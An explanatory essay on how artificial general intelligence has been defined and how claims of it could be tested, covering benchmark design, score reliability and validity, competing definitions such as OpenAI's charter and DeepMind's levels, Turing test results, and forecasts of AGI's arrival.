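# How to define and measure artificial general intelligence, and why passing human tests is weak evidence of it

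## What an AGI claim says and what a test score is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems with broad ability, as opposed to systems that do one job. Researchers and companies disagree about how broad and how good that ability must be, and which people to compare it with, and the field has no agreed test for AGI. Even so, on 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, closed a press briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not offer a definition, and told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark that Siegler (2026) also quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Jensen Huang, the head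 of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared the same month that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such declaration that year.

A listener cannot check a statement like that, because it has the form "this system has property P" with P left undefined. Wang (2007), in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (still updated), concludes that while researchers have no agreed way to measure AGI, claims that someone has achieved it are only personal opinions. That seems right for a claim made without a definition, but it is too strong for a claim that includes one. If the claim is "this system does these tasks at least as well as those people", others can check it, whether or not they would call the result AGI.

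People often cite test scores as evidence that a system is AGI. They reason that if it got a certain percentage on a hard test, it must be generally intelligent. Readers need to know what "AGI" has meant and what a test score is to judge that inference.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would set off an arms race that no country could risk losing. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in nearly any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious, as long as they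 could do work such as running a mine or planning a battle.

The phrase did not catch on at the time, and other people came up with it again about five years later. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. He thought its provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years afterwards. The term began to be used as the name of a research field with Goertzel and Pennachin's book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006). By Wang's account, about 40 researchers came to a first workshop that year, a conference series began in 2008,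 and a journal followed in 2009.

These people wanted a word for AI's original goal of building a thinking machine, because by the 1980s most of the field had moved to special-purpose programs. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel call such programs "narrow AI" and give chess-playing, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving as examples. Some of the programs were extremely good, but a chess program could only play chess, and they observe that no program of the day was good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general. An AGI would solve many kinds of complex problems in many domains and would direct itself while doing so. Pennachin and Goertzel also expected it to have its own thoughts, worries and feelings, whereas Gubrud was indifferent to whether his machines were conscious. The term therefore had at least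 two meanings when only a small group of people knew it.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil used an older phrase, "strong AI", for much the same thing. Goertzel had two complaints about it. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for a machine that had beaten the world chess champion, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "General intelligence" had a respectable history in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel counts the association with *g* among the name's strengths. The name also implies, based on findings about people, that abilities go together, so that testing a good sample of a few tells you about the rest. Pennachin and Goertzel warn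 that *g* is controversial even for people, and they remark that human intelligence is "not all that general", since so much of it serves vision, movement and social life.

Since then, many people have started using "AGI" to mean a system that outdoes humans. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains of this to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task. The first large language models were barely articulate but would attempt almost anything put to them in words. Someone who hears that a system "is AGI" should find out whether the speaker means that it is broad, that it outdoes humans, or both.

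### How developers train a language model, and how people test it

Today's AGI claims are mainly about language models, which developers train in stages. They first collect an enormous body of text (web pages, books, program code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and after the first five words the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. Since "Paris" is the word that actually follows, the training program works out which way to move each parameter to raise that probability slightly, then shifts them all by a tiny amount. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters a rule about capitals, but as Musser explains,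 predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and the parameters come to encode some of both.

At this point the model does little but continue text. If it is given a question, it may well respond with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. They also give it problems with checkable results, such as sums or programs that have to run, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. The model can use what it is given during a conversation or a test, but it keeps nothing afterwards unless the surrounding software stores it.

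Researchers test what a finished model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule may be an answer key for multiple-choice questions or a set of automatic checks for code. Essays and other open-ended work need a grader, either a person or another model. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model does correctly.

The harness is the software that runs a benchmark on a model. On a simple benchmark, it adds instructions to a question, sends both to the model, picks the answer out of the reply and compares it with the answer key. Even with this simple setup, a correct answer can score zero if the harness looks for the single letter B and the model writes a paragraph ending in "so the second option is correct". On harder tasks, the harness also determines whether the model may search the web or run code, how much of its earlier work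 it can still see, and how many attempts it gets.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a score. A model with a 60% chance of solving each problem scores about 60% with one attempt per problem. If it gets three attempts and only one has to succeed, its score rises to about 94%, assuming the attempts are independent, because the chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that misreads a problem once tends to misread it again. Whether three attempts are fair depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. They are easier to justify for a claim about programming, where a programmer can run the code, see it fail and fix it, than for a claim about prescribing drugs, where a wrong first answer can harm the patient.

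The test questions may also have been in the model's training text, since benchmarks and their answers end up on the web, where much of that text comes from. A held-out test is one whose questions the testers have kept from both the model and its developers. Developers who know the questions can tune the system towards them without putting them in the training text.

Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the best systems all score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish them. If one model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 97, the difference is a single question, and a mistake in the answer key could account for it. Saturation doesn't show that the systems have mastered the subject the tasks came from, just as top marks on a spelling test don't show that a class can write.

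### From a score to a conclusion

Exam designers have long had to defend their exams, and they have a vocabulary for reasoning from a score to a conclusion that also applies to AI.

A construct is the quality a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning ability or fitness to practise medicine. Nobody can observe a construct directly. Testers have only a set of answers and a score, which they hope reflect it.

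Reliability is how consistent that number would be if the same system took the test again, or took another version with different questions of the same kind. Some of the variation comes from which questions are chosen. Suppose a model would get 80% of all possible questions of some type right, and the benchmark contains 100 of them, drawn at random. The standard error of the score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, so about 95 times in 100, a fresh set of questions would give a score between 72% and 88%. A rival model that scores 83% on one such test may be no better. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 2 points. Language models' scores also vary because the models usually choose their words partly at random and because rewording a question can change the answer.

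Reliability is not enough, since a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for which conclusion. A driving-theory exam, for example, may be good evidence that a person knows the road signs but poor evidence that they can park.

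Many conclusions also depend on the comparison group, the people whose scores the result is compared with. Testers often report this comparison as a percentile, the percentage of the group that scored lower. Suppose a model scores 70 on a professional exam. Everyone who took the exam averaged 60, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10, while those who went on to qualify averaged 70. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the model is at about the 84th percentile of all candidates but the 50th percentile of those who qualified. Both figures are correct, but the first makes a much better headline. A percentile is therefore close to meaningless unless the comparison group is named.

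A score can be accurate in every one of these respects and still support the wrong conclusion. Suppose a school gives its eleven-year-olds 40 sums to decide who should join an advanced mathematics class. The test works, since year after year the children who do well on it also do well in the class. Then a teacher types the same sums into a pocket calculator. It gets all 40 right, would do so again tomorrow, and beats nearly every child in the school, with no cheating or marking errors. Yet it isn't ready for the class, because it can't read a word problem or follow a proof. The school's evidence came from children, in whom skill at sums goes together with many other abilities the class requires. The calculator lacks those abilities, and the sums never tested them directly.

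Unlike a calculator, a language model can read the word problem and often solve it. Only evidence about models can settle how far they resemble the children in this respect. The example shows that we should look at the link between the skill the test samples and the abilities the conclusion is about.

Anyone judging an AGI announcement should start with the definition, because people who see an impressive score first will be tempted to choose a definition that it satisfies. They should then examine the score itself, including what the test sampled, whether the questions had leaked, who the comparison group was, and what the test harness allowed. If the score is weak evidence, the system may still have the ability, so they should look for measures closer to the definition, such as performance on unfamiliar tasks or on long pieces of real work. They should reach a verdict only after these steps,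 and must state which definition it applies to.

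## Choosing a definition of AGI

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gathered about 70 expert definitions of intelligence and found that no two quite agreed, according to an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus. The many definitions of AGI differ mainly in what has to be measured, and a system can easily meet one and fail another.

### Economic value

The best-known definition of AGI comes from the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), reviews nine definitions and credits this one with two strengths. It sets conditions only on what a system can do, not on how it does it, and money offers a possible way to measure performance.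 But some abilities that seem to belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system might also be able to do work that the law prevents it from doing, and a measure of economic value would miss that ability.

The word "most" is also ambiguous, because we can measure work by pay or by number of jobs. Suppose an economy has ten lawyers who earn £300,000 each and ninety care workers who earn £30,000 each. The lawyers receive £3 million of the £5.7 million paid in wages, or about 53%. A system that could replace only the lawyers would do most of the valuable work if we measure by pay, but a tenth of it if we count jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann would say that "transformative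 AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived once agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Notes from the Circus gives the example of a translator, who does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. By the same reasoning, a system could gain or lose AGI status because wages shifted between occupations, even if the system itself stayed the same. OpenAI has not kept to the economic wording either. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", wording that does not mention work.

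For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In February 2026 they confirmed that the definition and the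 procedure still applied.

The clause lasted two more months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap, and that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both interpret this as the end of the AGI clause. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the expert panel is also gone, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI if it achieves it.

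An accountant can check a profit threshold, but it is a poor sign of general ability. A company could make $100 billion from a product that does one thing well, and a far more capable system could earn little in a price war. Fletcher and Khan add that the threshold may have rewarded the companies for delay and for being vague about what their systems could do. Under the April terms, OpenAI can declare that the AGI era has begun without changing what it owes Microsoft.

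### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that made no reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they proposed to score any agent, human or machine, with one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The agent is π, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a board game or a simulated factory. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards for every environment a computer could run.

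Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game with K = 3 and a maze with K = 5. (Real programs are much longer.) The game has a weight of 1/8 and the maze 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.2 in the maze, so it scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119. Agent B earns 0.5 in the game and a perfect 1 in the maze, so it scores 0.5/8 + 1/32 ≈ 0.094. A scores higher even though B earns more total reward, because the simpler environment counts four times as much.

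The formula captures breadth well. A chess program would get a low score however well it played, because it would collect reward in very few environments. But nobody can calculate the score, because nobody can calculate K in general. Suppose someone had a program that worked out K for any environment. With a few extra lines, it could go through all environments in order and output the first with a K above one billion bits. The extended program would then be a description of that environment much shorter than a billion bits. (If the original program were enormous, a bigger number than a billion would do.) This contradicts the environment's K, so no such program can exist.

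Michael Timothy Bennett, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, is not troubled by this because working approximations exist, as he points out in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025). He objects instead to the role of the interpreter, the reference machine that runs the programs. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K depends on the reference machine, and the formula gives no reason to choose one machine over another. If we switch to a machine on which the guessing game has K = 5 and the maze K = 3, agent A's score becomes about 0.053 and agent B's about 0.141, so B now ranks as more intelligent.

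The problem extends beyond toy examples. Notes from the Circus recounts how Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in 2015 that a suitable reference machine can bring any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter called the measure "entirely subjective". The formula therefore cannot settle whether a given language model is AGI, but it does show that anyone who adds up results from many tasks has chosen weights, intentionally or not, and that those weights can determine which system scores highest.

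### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues proposed their own scheme after reviewing the nine definitions. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The examples in the table are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow system | General system |
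|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
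| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults fluent and literate in English. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional. Morris and colleagues also hold that demonstrating the ability is enough, even if nobody uses the system.

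The scheme is most useful for explaining why people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models. He published a version of this view in 2023, which Morris and colleagues place at level 1. Legg's old description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits level 2. Morris and colleagues think the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to level 4. Someone told that a system is AGI can therefore ask for its level and get a more useful answer than yes or no.

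The scheme doesn't include a test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but probably short of 100%. This makes it unclear how to classify a system with a jagged profile, far above human level at some things and far below at others. A model that beats the median skilled adult on 80 of 100 tasks and does very poorly on the other 20 is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but falls well short if the threshold is 95.

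The comparison group also causes problems, even for the people who defined it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw. Under their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, which might well have lowered its rating.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the generality column has only two settings, narrow and general, and propose five levels of breadth instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) lists Morris and colleagues' scheme among "purportedly deflationary" accounts, which start from seemingly neutral aims such as a common language for comparing models. The label is partly fair, because Morris and colleagues want the benchmark to consist of tasks that people value, and someone has to decide which people count. Google DeepMind's *Measuring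 Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents the original levels as a first step and offers a list of human mental abilities to test.

### Adaptation with limited resources

All of these definitions are based on results. Pei Wang's 2019 definition, cited by Fletcher and Khan, instead describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A program that sorts a list of names has all the information and time it needs, so by this definition it shows no intelligence, however fast it runs. A doctor who has ten minutes to decide how to treat a stranger does show intelligence, because she has to act with limited information and time. François Chollet's closely related definition equates intelligence with efficiency at acquiring new skills.

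Building on Wang, Bennett would call a system AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He calls such a system an "artificial scientist". It would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. He also takes into account how much data and energy it needs to adapt. To show why data matters, he imagines two learners who watch the same three demonstrations of someone mending a table. Both can then mend tables perfectly, so a test on tables would not distinguish them. But if one learns more from each example, it will also be able to mend something the other can't, such as a chair.

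This applies directly to how developers make language models. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and that it would learn better than we do from far less reading. A defender of the models can answer that people don't start from nothing either, since evolution gave them some of their abilities, and that a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. People dispute whether this counts as adaptation, because the model normally keeps nothing it learned once the conversation ends.

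The adaptation view also has a measurement problem. Under Bennett's rule, system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and some others besides. This rule often can't rank two systems. A language model that can translate forty languages and a chemist who can run a laboratory can each do tasks the other can't, so neither ranks higher. The choice of definition also depends on what the reader wants to know. After using GPT-6 Astra, Goertzel told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. If this one man's impression is right, an employer might still pay a lot for the speed, which would count for much more under an economic definition than under the artificial-scientist definition.

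### Tests with a single pass mark

Some researchers have tried to avoid arguing over definitions by choosing a single feat as the test. Alan Turing's imitation game, from 1950, is the oldest such test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

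Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test at the University of California, San Diego, and published the results as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their 284 participants, some students and some recruited online, played 1,023 games. In each, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then said which was the person. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, in 56% of its games, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's own words into questions, in 23%.

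GPT-4.5 easily passed by Turing's standard, as interrogators were right only 27% of the time. Yet hardly anyone took this as proof of AGI, for good reasons. Much of the result depended on a persona that the researchers had designed, and without it GPT-4.5's win rate fell to 36%. The conversations were short, and the interrogators were not experts at detecting machines. Most importantly, Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of how humanlike a system seems, which is different from how intelligent it is. A machine that multiplied two eight-digit numbers in a second would lose at once. Morris and colleagues had already noted that in practice the test tends to show how easily people are fooled.

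The Turing test would be much harder if it lasted for hours and used expert interrogators who set problems and taught the system new things. Passing would then be stronger evidence of general intelligence, since the interrogators could probe almost any ability that can be tested through text. But the test would still penalise a system for being better than a person.

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, suggested an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. This improves on Turing's game because it measures useful work and allows partial credit. But thousands of separate programs, each built for one job, could pass it together, and nobody would call the collection a general intelligence. Nilsson saw this problem and argued that researchers should build general-purpose systems that could be taught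 any of these jobs. The test therefore also needs to require that one system do them all.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. It is a good test of coping with the unfamiliar, because every kitchen is different. But it also requires a capable body, so software without a robot would fail however intelligent it was, as would many disabled people who clearly have general intelligence. An engineering team that cared only about this test could also pass it with a machine specialized for kitchens.

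To avoid relying on a single task, the psychologist Gary Marcus proposes five, of which one system would have to manage at least three: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning mathematical proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues approve of attaching a test to a definition, but they doubt that passing would be enough. Failure on things that people can typically do is strong evidence against a claim of AGI, but success on a short published list is much weaker evidence for it, because developers can target those tasks.

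### The case for dropping the term

Some researchers would rather not use the term AGI. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers hotly debate whether AGI "means anything coherent at all", while companies and governments make large decisions based on it.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, denies that general intelligence exists. He argues that people are specialists who are good at the problems our ancestors faced and can't even imagine most of the problems they are bad at. He prefers the term "human-level AI". His argument is a fair point against the word "general", and Goertzel and Pennachin conceded much of it when they founded the field. But his term does little to help with measurement, because we would still have to decide which humans and which tasks to use.

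Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that AI's effects on the world don't change suddenly at any threshold of capability. They argue that businesses take years or decades to reorganise around a new technology, so a company's declaration of AGI, on any definition, gives nobody a reason to act. If they are right about the pace of adoption, a declaration matters less than people might assume from the headlines. But some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, can matter on the day a system acquires them, and a government might want to act before businesses have reorganised.

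Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of agreement on a goal and lets researchers put off saying what a system is for and who should benefit. They want specific goals, more variety in the goals researchers pursue, and more people involved in choosing them. Someone who accepts this as advice to laboratories may still need a way to assess a company's claim that it has built AGI.

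In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" is undefined, just as "this town is 40 kilometres away" is undefined without a starting point. The claim must specify a family of tasks, a distribution that fixes how often each kind of task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget for computing power, time, data and tools. Majumdar also argues that even a system that meets such a definition can lose its AGI status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks.

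A small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as an AGI. Suppose a system always succeeds at tasks of type X and always fails at type Y, and the pass mark is 90%. If 10% of the tasks are type Y, the system scores exactly 90% and is an AGI, but if 10.1% are, it scores 89.9% and isn't. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the success rate can't change by more than the share of tasks that were swapped. Fragility is a bigger worry when the mix stays the same but every task changes a little, for example because someone rewords each question. Then there is no mathematical guarantee that the success rate will fall only slightly, and only testing can show how far it falls.

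Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, and that a system therefore can't reliably certify itself. The argument is one of a family of well-known results about what one program can determine about another. It doesn't rule out ordinary evidence, such as a success rate on a random sample of tasks with a margin of error, which is the only kind of evidence we have for surgeons and pilots.

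Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, disagrees that the term "AGI" is too vague to use. He compares AGI to a destination that is clear from afar and that people dispute only as they approach. Someone driving from Madrid to Paris does not need to know where Paris officially begins. At the edge of the suburbs, two passengers can disagree about whether they have arrived, even though both know where the car has been heading.

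The vagueness of "AGI" seems defensible in the way people used the word for twenty years, as the name of a research goal. A researcher who said in 2006 that she was working towards AGI told her listeners that she wasn't building a narrow system such as a chess program. The vagueness matters once someone announces that AGI has arrived, because whether the announcement is true can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Majumdar's demand that a claim name its tasks and its budget is excessive for someone describing a goal, but entirely reasonable for someone claiming to have reached it.

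### What the definition does to a forecast

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on the definition chosen. The forecasting website Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI with concrete conditions. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used in the Loebner Prize, an old competition, and score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to. It must also reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. To count as the "first general AI system", a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial questioning, score well on a broad exam of academic knowledge and on hard programming problems, and, when connected to suitable robotic hardware, assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

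As of 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the first general one. The first question had about 1,800 forecasters and the second about 1,900.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a much more demanding definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong forecasting record, expected it in 2047. The experts gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI exists.

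| Forecast | What the system must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four specific tests, none of them physical | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Long Turing test, knowledge, programming, robotic assembly | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

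Different definitions explain only part of the roughly twenty-year gap. The forecasts also came from different people, and the institute's dates exclude the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. The two Metaculus questions are easier to compare because users of the same website answered both, and the change in definition still moves the date by four years. The question about a weakly general system also requires that its training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the web probably breaks that condition, so the question could stay open for reasons that have little to do with ability. Two people who quote "the forecast for AGI" as 2028 and 2050 may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing.

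### Five choices to make before testing

To make any definition of AGI testable, people have to settle five things, and they should do so before they see any scores.

The first step in defining AGI is to choose a comparison group, because "better than humans" can mean better than a random adult, a "well-educated adult" (the standard in one recent definition), the median professional, or the best person alive in each field. A phone app beats a random adult at chess, but saying it beats a grandmaster is a different claim. A definition that covers many tasks has to specify the human competitor for each.

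The definition should also set the range of tasks by stating whether physical work is included, whether the system has to learn anything new during the test, and how much each kind of task counts. The example of the lawyers and care workers shows what happens if nobody fixes these weights. It is best to list the task types in advance, then pick the actual tasks at random from each type and keep them from the developers.

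A pass mark needs to specify both how well the system must do on a given task, such as matching the median professional, and the share of tasks on which it must do so. If a model reaches that level on 80 tasks out of 100, whether it passes depends only on the required share, so the definition needs to give that share as a number instead of saying "most".

Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. It is easy to overlook because a single success shows that the system can do the task. Reliability matters because much real work requires many steps in sequence. If a job has 20 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to catch its errors, it completes the whole job only about 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). Morris and colleagues objected on the same grounds to the claim that the models of 2023 were already AGI.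 They argued that it isn't enough for a model to write code or do mathematics if it can't do so reliably.

Finally, a definition has to say what the harness may provide, including help from other AI models or from a person who steps in when the system gets stuck, and how much the system may spend. It also has to say what help the people in the comparison may use and how much they may spend. For example, Morris and colleagues say we should judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a modern car with its driver-assistance features switched on, since that is the realistic alternative.

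Together, these choices produce a claim like this: "The system attempts 200 tasks drawn at random from the desk work of ten named professions, with web access, no human help and at most $50 of computing per task. On 90% of the tasks in each profession, experts who don't know who did the work judge the system's to be at least as good as the median qualified professional's. The system repeats this success in nine runs out of ten." Someone could test this claim, even if they think it sets too low or too high a standard for AGI.

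## Why an exam score means less for a language model than for a person

Few AGI announcements make a claim that precise. Companies have more often published exam results. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI compared the model's marks on school, law-school and graduate admission tests with those of human candidates, and the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 contain similar tables. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) cites these examples and argues that such scores are not strong evidence of humanlike traits. Whether that is right depends on what gives a person's exam score its meaning.

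### How exam questions earn their place

The designers of a large exam don't rely on their own sense of which questions are good. Jeremy Roschelle, who studies how people learn, describes the procedure in Communications of the ACM. Designers write a large bank of questions and try them on a sample of students. They keep a question if it discriminates, meaning that strong candidates get it right more often than weak ones, and throw it out otherwise. More than 300 medical students tried each of the US medical licensing questions that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*

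Item response theory is the usual mathematics for this step. It gives each question, or "item", its own curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a candidate answers the item correctly. θ (theta) is the candidate's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises with ability around that point.

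Take an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1. For an average candidate, θ − b is −1, so P = 1/(1 + exp(1.5)) ≈ 18%. A candidate at θ = 1 has a 50% chance, and one at θ = 2 has an 82% chance, so a right answer is decent evidence of ability. If a were only 0.3, those chances would be 43% for the average candidate and 57% at θ = 2, and the designers would probably drop the item. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) uses a longer version of the formula that allows for guessing. With four options and a 25% floor for guessing, the average candidate's chance on the first item rises from 18% to about 39%.

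Designers estimate a and b from people's answers because nobody can work them out by reading the question. A value such as "b = 1" therefore describes how those people did.

### From a few questions to many skills

An exam tests a small part of what its users care about. A university that admits students on a three-hour test wants to know how they will cope with years of essays and laboratory work. The test helps predict this because human abilities are positively correlated, a pattern that Charles Spearman reported among schoolchildren in 1904 and that psychologists attribute to a general factor, *g*. An admissions office doesn't need to know the cause, as long as the pattern holds among its applicants.

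Suppose scores in mathematics and reading correlate at 0.5 and follow bell curves. If an applicant is two standard deviations above average in mathematics, our best guess is that she is one standard deviation above average in reading, and the chance that she reads better than average is about 88%. With no correlation, that chance would be 50%, whatever her mathematics score.

Human candidates also share a background. A medical student who sits a written licensing exam has spent years with patients and teachers, so the exam can leave out much of what she learned from them. Exam designers can check whether these omissions matter by comparing scores with other measures of performance.

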